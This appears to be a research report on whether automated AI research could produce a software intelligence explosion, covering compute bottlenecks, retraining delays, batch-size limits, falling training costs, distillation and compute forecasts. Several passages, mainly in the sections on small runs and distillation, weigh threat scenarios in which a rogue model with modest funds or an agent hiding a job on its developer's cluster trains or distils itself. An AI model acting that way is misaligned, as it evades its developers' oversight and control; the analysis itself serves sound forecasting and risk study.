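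### Algorithms that need larger training runs

The calibration treats efficiency and training compute as interchangeable, so that algorithms twice as efficient are as good as twice the compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this fails:

*C = min(A, T) · T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, in suitable units. With *T* at 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises *C* from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving *A* further to 1,000 leaves *C* at 10,000 unless *T* also increases. If *T* rises to 1,000, *C* reaches 1,000,000. AI researchers on fixed hardware could therefore discover excellent algorithms that wouldn't raise capability without more training compute.

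The world is unlikely to be this extreme, but there is some evidence that past improvements have helped more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is otherwise optimistic about the software loop, but concedes that this effect could very plausibly block the loop. If progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, the return to research also halves, and Ho and Whitfill's figure for it falls from 0.96 to 0.48.

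Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With fixed hardware, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do. This makes past progress a poor guide to what researchers would find under a limit, but it does not show that equally good methods for small runs exist.

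### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then measure how much each team improved a model. Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets randomly. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, to see whether extra labour helps less when compute is short.

The trial would need to compare teams with very different amounts of labour. With ten times the labour and the same compute, a team should work 2.4 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0, a gap that ordinary differences between teams could hide. With a hundred times the labour, the figures are 3.9 and 10. Nobody could hire that many people for a trial, but a company could run that many AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. The trial would need to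 count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute for their experiments.

They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would be cheap and could show which input matters more now. It would show little about the ceiling, because the predicted gains from doubling labour differ by only a few hundredths across the disputed values of *ρ*.

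A different experiment could test whether research depends on near-frontier runs. Researchers would develop improvements using only small models, then test them in progressively larger ones. If the gains persisted, a company could do most of its research with small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's second version would matter much less. The sceptic would have a strong case if the gains disappeared or their ranking changed as the models grew. Ho and Whitfill point out that the final test needs enough compute for a leading training run, and only a few companies have that much.

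No results from randomised trials of this kind appear to be public. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned to run some, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside AI companies as future work.

The closest test so far is one by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human programmers also compete. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and their costs combine the compute for running them with the compute for their experiments. The test suggests that spending more on these agents soon stopped helping, but it cannot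 show whether they ran short of compute or of ideas.

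## How training time slows successive generations

Even with enough compute for its experiments, a company could have to wait before the results improved the AI systems doing its research. A new training method improves those systems only once the company has trained a model with it, which takes weeks or months. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, asks whether this delay would stop software progress from accelerating or only make it accelerate more slowly.

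### One extra doubling

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software has to double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles, so a lower number means faster acceleration. His rough median estimate, once AI does all the research, is 5, but he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

That estimate leaves out training. To include it, Davidson treats each generation of AI as two steps, in which researchers improve the software and the company then trains a new model. The overall pace doubles only if both steps take half as long:

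1. Five doublings of software efficiency make the research twice as fast, as before.
2. A sixth doubling lets the company train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half as long on the same chips.

The company uses the sixth doubling for speed and gets no extra capability from it, so *N* rises from 5 to 6 and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises *N* to 2 and acceleration takes twice as long. Retraining always adds one doubling, so it matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest, but it never turns acceleration into a slowdown.

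The argument slightly overstates the delay because it puts the steps one after the other, when researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains. It also assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added the extra doubling to a larger simulation with fixed compute, and it made almost no difference. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 56% without retraining and 57% with it. For ten years of progress, it was 17% and 19%. One reason is that acceleration is slow at their median settings. In their model,

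*N = 1 / (p · (1 − 1/r))*

where *r* is the return to research and *p* is how many times the pace doubles when research labour doubles. With *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, *N* is 20, so one more doubling adds only 5%. The adjustment also helps when progress is fading, because a company can then let its training runs get longer again.

### Starting from a long run

Davidson's note also contains a spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It makes these assumptions:

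- A company has just used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all its research.
- The company puts the same computing power into further progress, half for software research and half for more training.
- Software improves about ten times as fast as today at the start.
- The AI researchers' productivity grows in proportion to the total effective compute in their training.

In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect at once. With *N* = 3, the modelled process takes about 5 months in this version and 16 months with retraining, or 10 months with retraining if the initial training run lasts 30 days instead of 100. Davidson concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months if training still takes about three months when it begins, unless the company can improve its models a great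 deal without retraining.

The process "ends" when software efficiency reaches infinity, which is where the mathematics breaks down. With *N* = 3, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before (2^(−1/3)). If the first takes a month, infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 0.79), or about 4.8 months. Real software would reach some limit first, so the figures of 5, 10 and 16 months are useful for comparing the versions but not for predicting when anything would happen.

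Retraining causes a delay in the spreadsheet because better methods improve only the new training, which at first is small compared with the 100 days already done. Total effective compute is 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (The text of the note gives 100 times for the last figure, so "rough" is a fair description.)

For *N* = 3, the simple argument would extend the 5 months to less than 7, far short of 16. Davidson attributes the gap to different starting points. The simple argument fits a gradual shift to automated research. It assumes that companies shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so a run takes about a tenth as long by the time software is improving ten times as fast. The spreadsheet fits a sudden jump, because it combines the tenfold pace with a run that still takes 100 days.

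The division of compute probably matters as well. By Davidson's figures, giving research only half the compute raises the initial doubling time of cumulative research from 30 to 60 days. That alone would stretch a 5-month process to about 10 months, which is also the spreadsheet's result for a 30-day training run. Much of the delay may therefore come from training using up compute rather than from waiting for runs to finish. Companies need not divide their compute equally, and Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. But a company that used less compute for training would also take longer to turn its new methods into better models.

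### How long training takes now

Davidson's assumption of three months is in line with the published figures, though few exist for recent leading models. Meta's count of interruptions in training Llama 3 covered 54 days. According to DeepSeek figures cited by Live in the Future, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which comes to about 57 days.

Training runs have been getting longer, not shorter. In data on 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). It expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because very long runs waste money. A run that has to finish by a certain date gets more computing time if it starts earlier, but it then starts with older methods and chips. If these improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of length *L*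 achieves effective compute proportional to

*L · e^(−gL)*

which is highest at *L = 1/g*. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. So *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months.

By this formula, companies would want shorter runs if software progress sped up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, *g* would be about 11.3 and the best run length would be about a month. Doubling *g* halves the best length, as Davidson's simple argument requires. However, the blog post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compares this theory with past runs and finds that nearly all of the theory's upper limits hold, but that the data do not support its account of how developers choose the length.

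### How far a run can be shortened

A training run cannot be shortened at will because its steps have to happen in order. Each step uses one batch of data and starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A company with more chips can shorten the run by using bigger batches, which reduces the number of steps, or by making each step faster.

Bigger batches help because they give a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but beyond some size the estimate is already good enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a standard approximation for the progress made in one step:

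*progress = maximum progress / (1 + n/b)*

Here *b* is the batch size and *n* measures how noisy the gradients are. A batch of size *n* achieves half the maximum progress. A batch four times as large achieves 80%, so the company pays for four times the computation and gets 1.6 times the progress.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20% more steps than it would if bigger batches were still fully efficient. In models with up to 1.2 billion weights, they found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula for a run on *D* tokens:

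*critical batch size ≈ 22.9 · D^0.47 tokens*

For 20 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 41 million tokens and roughly 490,000 steps. Ten times as much data would allow a batch three times as large but would still need 3.4 times as many steps. These estimates extrapolate a long way from small models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, that the original theory of critical batch size does not fit a learning-rate schedule that developers now use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a finding by Merrill and colleagues that the critical batch size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off during training, so a run cannot use its largest batches from the beginning.

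Better optimisers can raise the limit. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, report that two newer optimisers kept training stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did worse as batches grew. They used one of the newer optimisers, Muon, to train a 30-billion-weight model on 3 trillion tokens. Tripling the batch from 25 to 75 million tokens cut the number of steps from about 120,000 to just over 40,000. The average coding score fell only slightly, from 62.2 to 61.9, but the score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 58.2 to 55.6. These runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so it is unclear whether such large batches work as well at the scale of leading models.

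Communication delay limits the speed of each training step. Data has to pass through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the minimum delay for each multiplication, including the network, at about 9 millionths of a second. In a model with 100 blocks of two layers, a step then takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second, however many chips share the work. At their assumed batch of 4 million tokens, a run on 20 trillion tokens has 5 million steps and takes at least five hours.

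Efficiency would suffer long before that. As mentioned earlier, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that data movement limits efficient training to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a figure that assumes a three-month run. In their formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available, so a run the size of Grok 4's could finish in about two weeks on roughly a million H100s without losing much efficiency. Beyond that point, eight times as many chips would make the run only four or five times as fast. The two-week estimate is very approximate, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their limits on size could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, which would change the two weeks by a factor of about three or ten. They also use a batch size that is small by current standards. In their formula, a batch ten times as large would let the same run finish ten times as fast, given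 enough chips.

A company with fixed hardware would probably run short of chips first. Even OpenAI, using all its chips, would need almost nine days for a training run the size of Grok 4's. So halving a three-month run of that size twice, to about three weeks, looks feasible.

It looks harder for the run in Davidson's spreadsheet. His 10^29 FLOP in 100 days is already about four times what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider efficient on H100s with a small batch. If better algorithms halve both the compute and the duration, the largest efficient run shrinks to a quarter of its size while the actual run shrinks only to half, so the ratio of the actual run to the efficient one doubles each time. Larger batches and faster connections could make up for several halvings, but not for an unlimited number, so one doubling would eventually become harder to achieve.

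Long tasks set a minimum duration for reinforcement learning. If a model needs two hours to attempt a task and training takes 500 rounds of attempts, the run lasts at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, unless the rounds overlap. More chips can run more attempts at once, but they don't shorten a single attempt unless they also make the model faster.

### Improving a model without a full new run

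The delay matters less if a company can improve its AI researchers without training a new model. Ways to do this include better scaffolds, small adapters, and more efficient inference, which lets the same chips run more copies of an existing model. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast on AMD chips within 26 days of its release. Most of that gain came from fixing software that had worked badly at first, so a model that already ran well would gain much less.

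Davidson and Houlden list more general methods, such as storing weights with fewer bits, removing unneeded weights and sending easy tasks to smaller models. They think it fairly likely that *r* would stay above 1 even if AI research made models cheaper to run but no more capable. But they start from data on how much training efficiency rose as the number of researchers grew, and some of those gains come from smaller models that a company would still have to train.

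The recent evidence for post-training is stronger, though indirect. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Reasoning models may also have had better pretraining, and they use more compute to answer, so post-training may not explain the whole difference, and it is not always quick.

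A company could also keep training the same weights indefinitely and adopt better methods along the way. Ordinary training makes this awkward because it lowers the learning rate towards a planned end. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights. This matched the usual schedules for a model with 151 million weights, and training could resume from any checkpoint. Epoch AI thinks developers can also add new chips during a run. New data or a better optimiser can help an old model from the next step onwards, but many changes to the network's design would make its existing weights useless.

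Davidson already assumes in his spreadsheet that continued training works. The new training adds to the original 100 days, so the 16 months already include this workaround. He mentions that Erdil built a version in which the company must train each new model from scratch. Such a company would lose the benefit of its earlier training every time it changed the network's design, and would have to decide whether each improvement was worth another full run.

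## The falling cost of a given capability

The training costs given so far are for today's chips and methods. Both are improving, so a few years from now the same capability may not need the very large amounts of compute in premise 2.

### Better chips and better methods

Two things make a fixed level of capability cheaper to reach. Chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, and better methods reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The second is a rise in algorithmic efficiency. The cost of a run is the number of FLOP it needs divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys, so the two effects multiply. If methods become *a* times as efficient each year and chips deliver *h* times as many FLOP per dollar, a run that costs *C* today will cost

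*C / (a · h)^t*

after *t* years. With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year.

The estimates of *h* agree fairly well. Cottier and colleagues estimate 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 1.38, and Epoch AI uses 1.35. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach compares the rental prices of a Google TPU in 2019 and an H100 in 2024 and finds that a dollar bought 11 times as much peak speed in 2024, or a factor of 1.6 a year. But he credits the H100 with 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its normal 16-bit speed. At the normal speed, the gain is a factor of 5.5 over the five years, or about 1.4 a year.

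Hardware prices don't always follow the trend, as this year's rise in H100 rents shows.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. The figure of about three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. The paper estimates how much of the improvement came from larger models and more data, and attributes the rest to better methods. It finds that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a factor of 64 a year at one end and 1.5 at the other. The estimate is therefore imprecise, and it covers only pretraining.

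*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with two others, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. Its author doubts that progress follows the steady exponential these figures seem to describe.

More recent estimates use benchmarks, which also reflect post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method. The paper's central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about six each year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

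The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. It estimates how quickly followers can match what a leader has already done. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute for their time. Along that line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

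This measure is the most relevant for somebody who wants to copy an existing capability cheaply, but it probably overstates how much the cost of a generally capable model has fallen. A trend line through the most efficient models gives a lot of weight to any that did unusually well on the tests, perhaps because their developers trained for those tests or because the questions had leaked into the training data. Many later models are also reasoning models, so some of the money apparently saved on training is spent on inference instead.

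Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He thinks the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by a factor of nearly ten.

### Why small runs gain less

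All these estimates assume one rate for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested that assumption by experiment. The 2024 study implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the important inventions of that period to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, these inventions made training less than 10 times as efficient. From other research, they estimated that the inventions they had not tested would add less than another tenfold gain, for a total of less than 100-fold.

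Much of the missing gain appeared only when Gundlach and colleagues trained larger models. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In their experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most smaller refinements, including better optimisers, seemed to help about equally at every size.

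A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is a factor of 2.5 a year, while a 100-fold gain is a factor of only 1.5. Anyone limited to small runs has therefore benefited much less from the field's progress than the leading developers. This would include a rogue model with $1 million or an agent trying to hide a small job on its developer's cluster.

The same effect could slow the fall in the price of today's best capabilities. If future inventions save the most compute in large training runs, as the transformer does, each new invention will help less with matching today's best models, because the runs needed to match them will be getting smaller.

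Having little compute is less of a handicap in finding new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and the compute used to develop them. Half would still have been possible with hardware capped at eight H100s, or with total operations capped at the number used to train GPT-2. Some methods also work well in small models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) combined several methods that do not depend on scale and got the equivalent of up to 3.5 times as much compute. A group that has already adopted these methods cannot get this gain again.

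### From $500 million to $1 million

Suppose a training run costs $500 million today, a little less than the depreciation and electricity for a run the size of Grok 4's. For the same capability to cost $1 million, the cost has to fall 500-fold. Through better methods alone, this takes

*t = ln 500 / ln a*

years. The table also shows the time with chips that deliver 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year.

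| Source of the estimate | Annual gain from methods | Years, methods alone | Years, with better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5 | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| MIRI, low | 16 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, high | 60 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

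Better chips nearly halve the time at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress but hardly change it at the fastest. The time therefore depends mostly on algorithmic efficiency, which nobody has measured well. A government that expected a capability to stay out of reach of small groups for five years could be right on the historical estimate, but on MIRI's estimate those groups could have it more than three years sooner.

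By the time the run costs $1 million, the leading developers will presumably have far more capable models. The falling cost makes today's level of capability cheap to reach later, but reaching it then would not mean keeping up with those developers.

### The case of GPT-2

GPT-2 is the best-documented case of a capability getting cheaper, because programmers have trained models that match it many times. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares his training run with OpenAI's original. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes an earlier attempt by Karpathy.

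| Year | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 32 TPUs | 168 hours | About $43,000 |
| 2024 (Karpathy) | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 (Karpathy) | 8 H100s | 3 hours | About $73 |

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. The chips' peak speeds and rental prices give a way to divide the fall between its two causes. The 2026 run used about 94 times less computing capacity than the original, and each unit of capacity was about 6.3 times cheaper, for a combined factor of roughly 590. Better methods and better use of the chips therefore contributed a factor of about 1.9 a year, and cheaper hardware about 1.3. At the same overall rate, the cost of the $500 million run would fall to $1 million in nearly seven years.

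Cunningham and colleagues give a larger figure. They write that algorithmic progress alone cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. They cite no source. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) credits the figure, in a note, to Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, and describes it as a gain in compute efficiency. Neither document shows the calculation.

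Combining other evidence gives a figure close to 700. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. The competition fixes the training data, but Gundlach estimates that better data and better ways of using it contributed roughly another tenfold for a model of this size, bringing the total to about 300. If software also came to use the chips two or three times as efficiently after 2019, the total would be between 600 and 900. It is unknown whether Whitfill reached his figure this way.

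The 700-fold and 94-fold gains need not contradict each other, because Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2, not the smallest, and compared average scores on 22 tests instead of prediction error. Gundlach estimates the gain from data for that model at only three or four times. His estimates are rough because OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training data.

The speedrun also shows how much an annual rate depends on its starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5 times a year. But the competitors started from a design close to 2019's and, as METR notes, spent much of 2024 catching up with methods others had already found. Over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain is about 1.6 times a year, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs. A newcomer can improve much faster than the field by adopting several years of published discoveries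 at once, but only until it catches up.

GPT-2 was never very expensive to train, so this case is evidence about small runs. METR warns that training 124 million weights is probably very different from training more than 100 billion, and the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of its methods are unlikely to work in larger models.

### Why the trend might not continue

Extrapolating any of these rates assumes that gains will continue steadily, but some past gains were large single steps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* finds that the transformer alone was equivalent to nearly two years of average progress, and no one can predict when a comparable invention will come.

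Other gains have a ceiling. A program that uses 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast by using the chip better. The speedrun is also limited, because loading the data and starting the program take up a noticeable part of a run that lasts less than a minute and a half. Gundlach thinks training could still become several orders of magnitude more efficient, especially with larger changes to the network's design.

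Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Epoch AI's review suggests that data could explain most of it, while Gundlach emphasizes more how developers use their data, for instance by not repeating the same texts many times. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering bad text out of the pretraining data brings a gain only once, although developers may be able to keep producing better data for post-training. Such data can be expensive, and estimates based on training compute leave out the money a developer spends on having experts write it or other models generate it. A run that needs a tenth of the FLOP may therefore save much less than nine-tenths of the money.

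Training data can also make a model look more capable than it is. In HellaSwag, one of the tests Karpathy used, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gundlach points out that the newer training data may resemble that test more closely without being better for other tasks.

The trend could also speed up if AI takes over the search for better methods. METR looked for signs of this in public records of seven optimisation problems, including the speedrun, file compression and the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration up to August 2026. AI produced five of the speedrun improvements, a fairly small share of the total. Over the same period, reports of security flaws in software rose sharply, so AI has clearly accelerated some kinds of discovery. METR thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are finding better training methods faster than before and keeping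 them secret. If so, the cost of a given capability would fall first for the companies that already have the most compute.

### Learning from a stronger model

A developer that is behind can save much more by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest form, the developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce the same answers. A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the answer alone because they include how likely the teacher was to produce other tokens.

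Distillation takes little compute because the student doesn't have to repeat the teacher's search for solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail a hard task many times before it finds a method that works. A student can start from a successful solution, written out step by step.

The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic says MiniMax extracted from Claude give an idea of the cost. If each answer averaged 500 tokens, the answers would total 6.5 billion tokens and cost $65,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Training all the weights of a 35-billion-weight student on them once would take about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or $2,600 of H100 time at the prices used earlier. A small company or a rogue model with some income could afford this.

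The student might not become as good as Claude. It learns mainly what the questions cover, and a small network may not be able to do everything a large one can. It also needs a base model to start from, although anyone can download one. Even so, distillation probably explains part of the very fast catch-up that MIRI found, since a count of the student's training compute leaves out everything that went into the teacher.

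A leading developer cannot save money this way on its next advance because it has no stronger model to copy. It can distil its largest model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. It can also have a model attempt many problems and train that model on the answers that pass a test, but then the developer pays for all the attempts itself.

The same limit applies to a model trying to retrain itself. If it is already the best, it would gain little from training on its own unchecked answers. If it has fallen behind, it could buy a better model's outputs and train on them to catch up partway, unless the company selling them noticed and closed the account. No company can cut off access to a published model in this way, but a rogue model that found a better published model could run it instead of training on its outputs.

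## What compute forecasts imply

The falling cost of reaching a given capability indicates when a small group could afford to train something like today's models. The gap between that group and the leaders would then depend on how fast the leaders' compute grows. Their compute has grown very quickly since 2020, and forecasters disagree about how long that growth can last.

### What outsiders can measure

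Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). But data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest run with a public estimate. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and neither seems to have a public compute estimate. If the trend has held, the largest run by December 2026 is about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's.

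Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, since installation takes months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes part of the total to five developers: 1.7 million to OpenAI, 1.6 million to Google DeepMind, 1.2 million to Anthropic, 1.0 million to Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use their chips for other work.

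Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with about six in 2023, when the H100 led a surge in supply. The signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

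The table lists these figures alongside Epoch AI's data on single sites and on capital spending by the largest cloud companies. The spending projection, from *The Epoch Brief* (2026), rises to more than $1 trillion in 2027.

| Measure | Recent value | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (July 2025) | 5 times |
| All AI chips sold | 20 million H100s (end of 2025) | 3 times |
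| OpenAI's computing power | 1.7 million H100s (end of 2025) | 4 times |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 1.1 million H100s (planned for July 2026) | 3.3 times |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 1.1 gigawatts (spring 2026) | 2.3 times |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | $770 billion (projected for 2026) | 1.7 times |

Training runs have grown faster than anything else in the table, and they cannot do so indefinitely. On the fivefold trend, the largest run at the end of 2028 would take about 1.35 × 10^29 FLOP. It would need 27 million H100s to finish in 145 days at the speed assumed in the cost estimates. If OpenAI's computing power keeps quadrupling every year, the company will have about 110 million by then, and the run will use a quarter of them. If it grows 2.5 times a year, like the supply of new chips, the company will have 27 million, and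 the run will leave none for experiments or customers. The trend would pass 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027, and above that level moving data between chips starts to reduce efficiency.

### The case for a slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the chip industry has grown because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that they used between 15% and 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry does.

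Keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or 7% to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly if spending levels off, because constant spending still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

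Delays in construction could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, since nobody knows what it would earn. They are more likely to pay for a smaller step, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide on the next one. The more a developer spends, the longer each step takes:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Delay |
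|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

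Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI calculates that the lengthening delays would postpone this until about 2035. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that delays grow only half as fast as it estimates, which would make the slowdown smaller. The argument applies to a company's total compute. The company's largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if it devoted a larger share of its compute to training.

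Supplying electricity causes some of these delays. American power plants with capacities between 100 and 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years to build. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site doubles every ten months, which would take it past 4 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

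Money may also run short. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth would rely more on borrowing or other outside finance. In August, though, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and they think this is obviously already happening inside AI companies. But investors still provide most of the money, so spending could fall if they lost confidence, even while revenue was rising.

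Local opposition can delay a particular site for years, because residents can contest its permits, noise, and use of water and electricity. But a company with several possible sites can build elsewhere, so opposition would limit the total amount built only if it spread faster than companies could find new sites.

### What companies have built since

The leading developers had not slowed their spending on compute by late 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold each year. Both rates are well above the 2.2 times in the argument about delays.

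Construction has also been fast. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Epoch AI recorded no working chips at its successor, Colossus 2, in February 2025, but the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in October and 560,000 by the following April. Meta's Prometheus site went from nothing in September 2025 to the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in late May 2026. Meta's still larger Hyperion site was once expected in late 2029 or 2030, but is now planned to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

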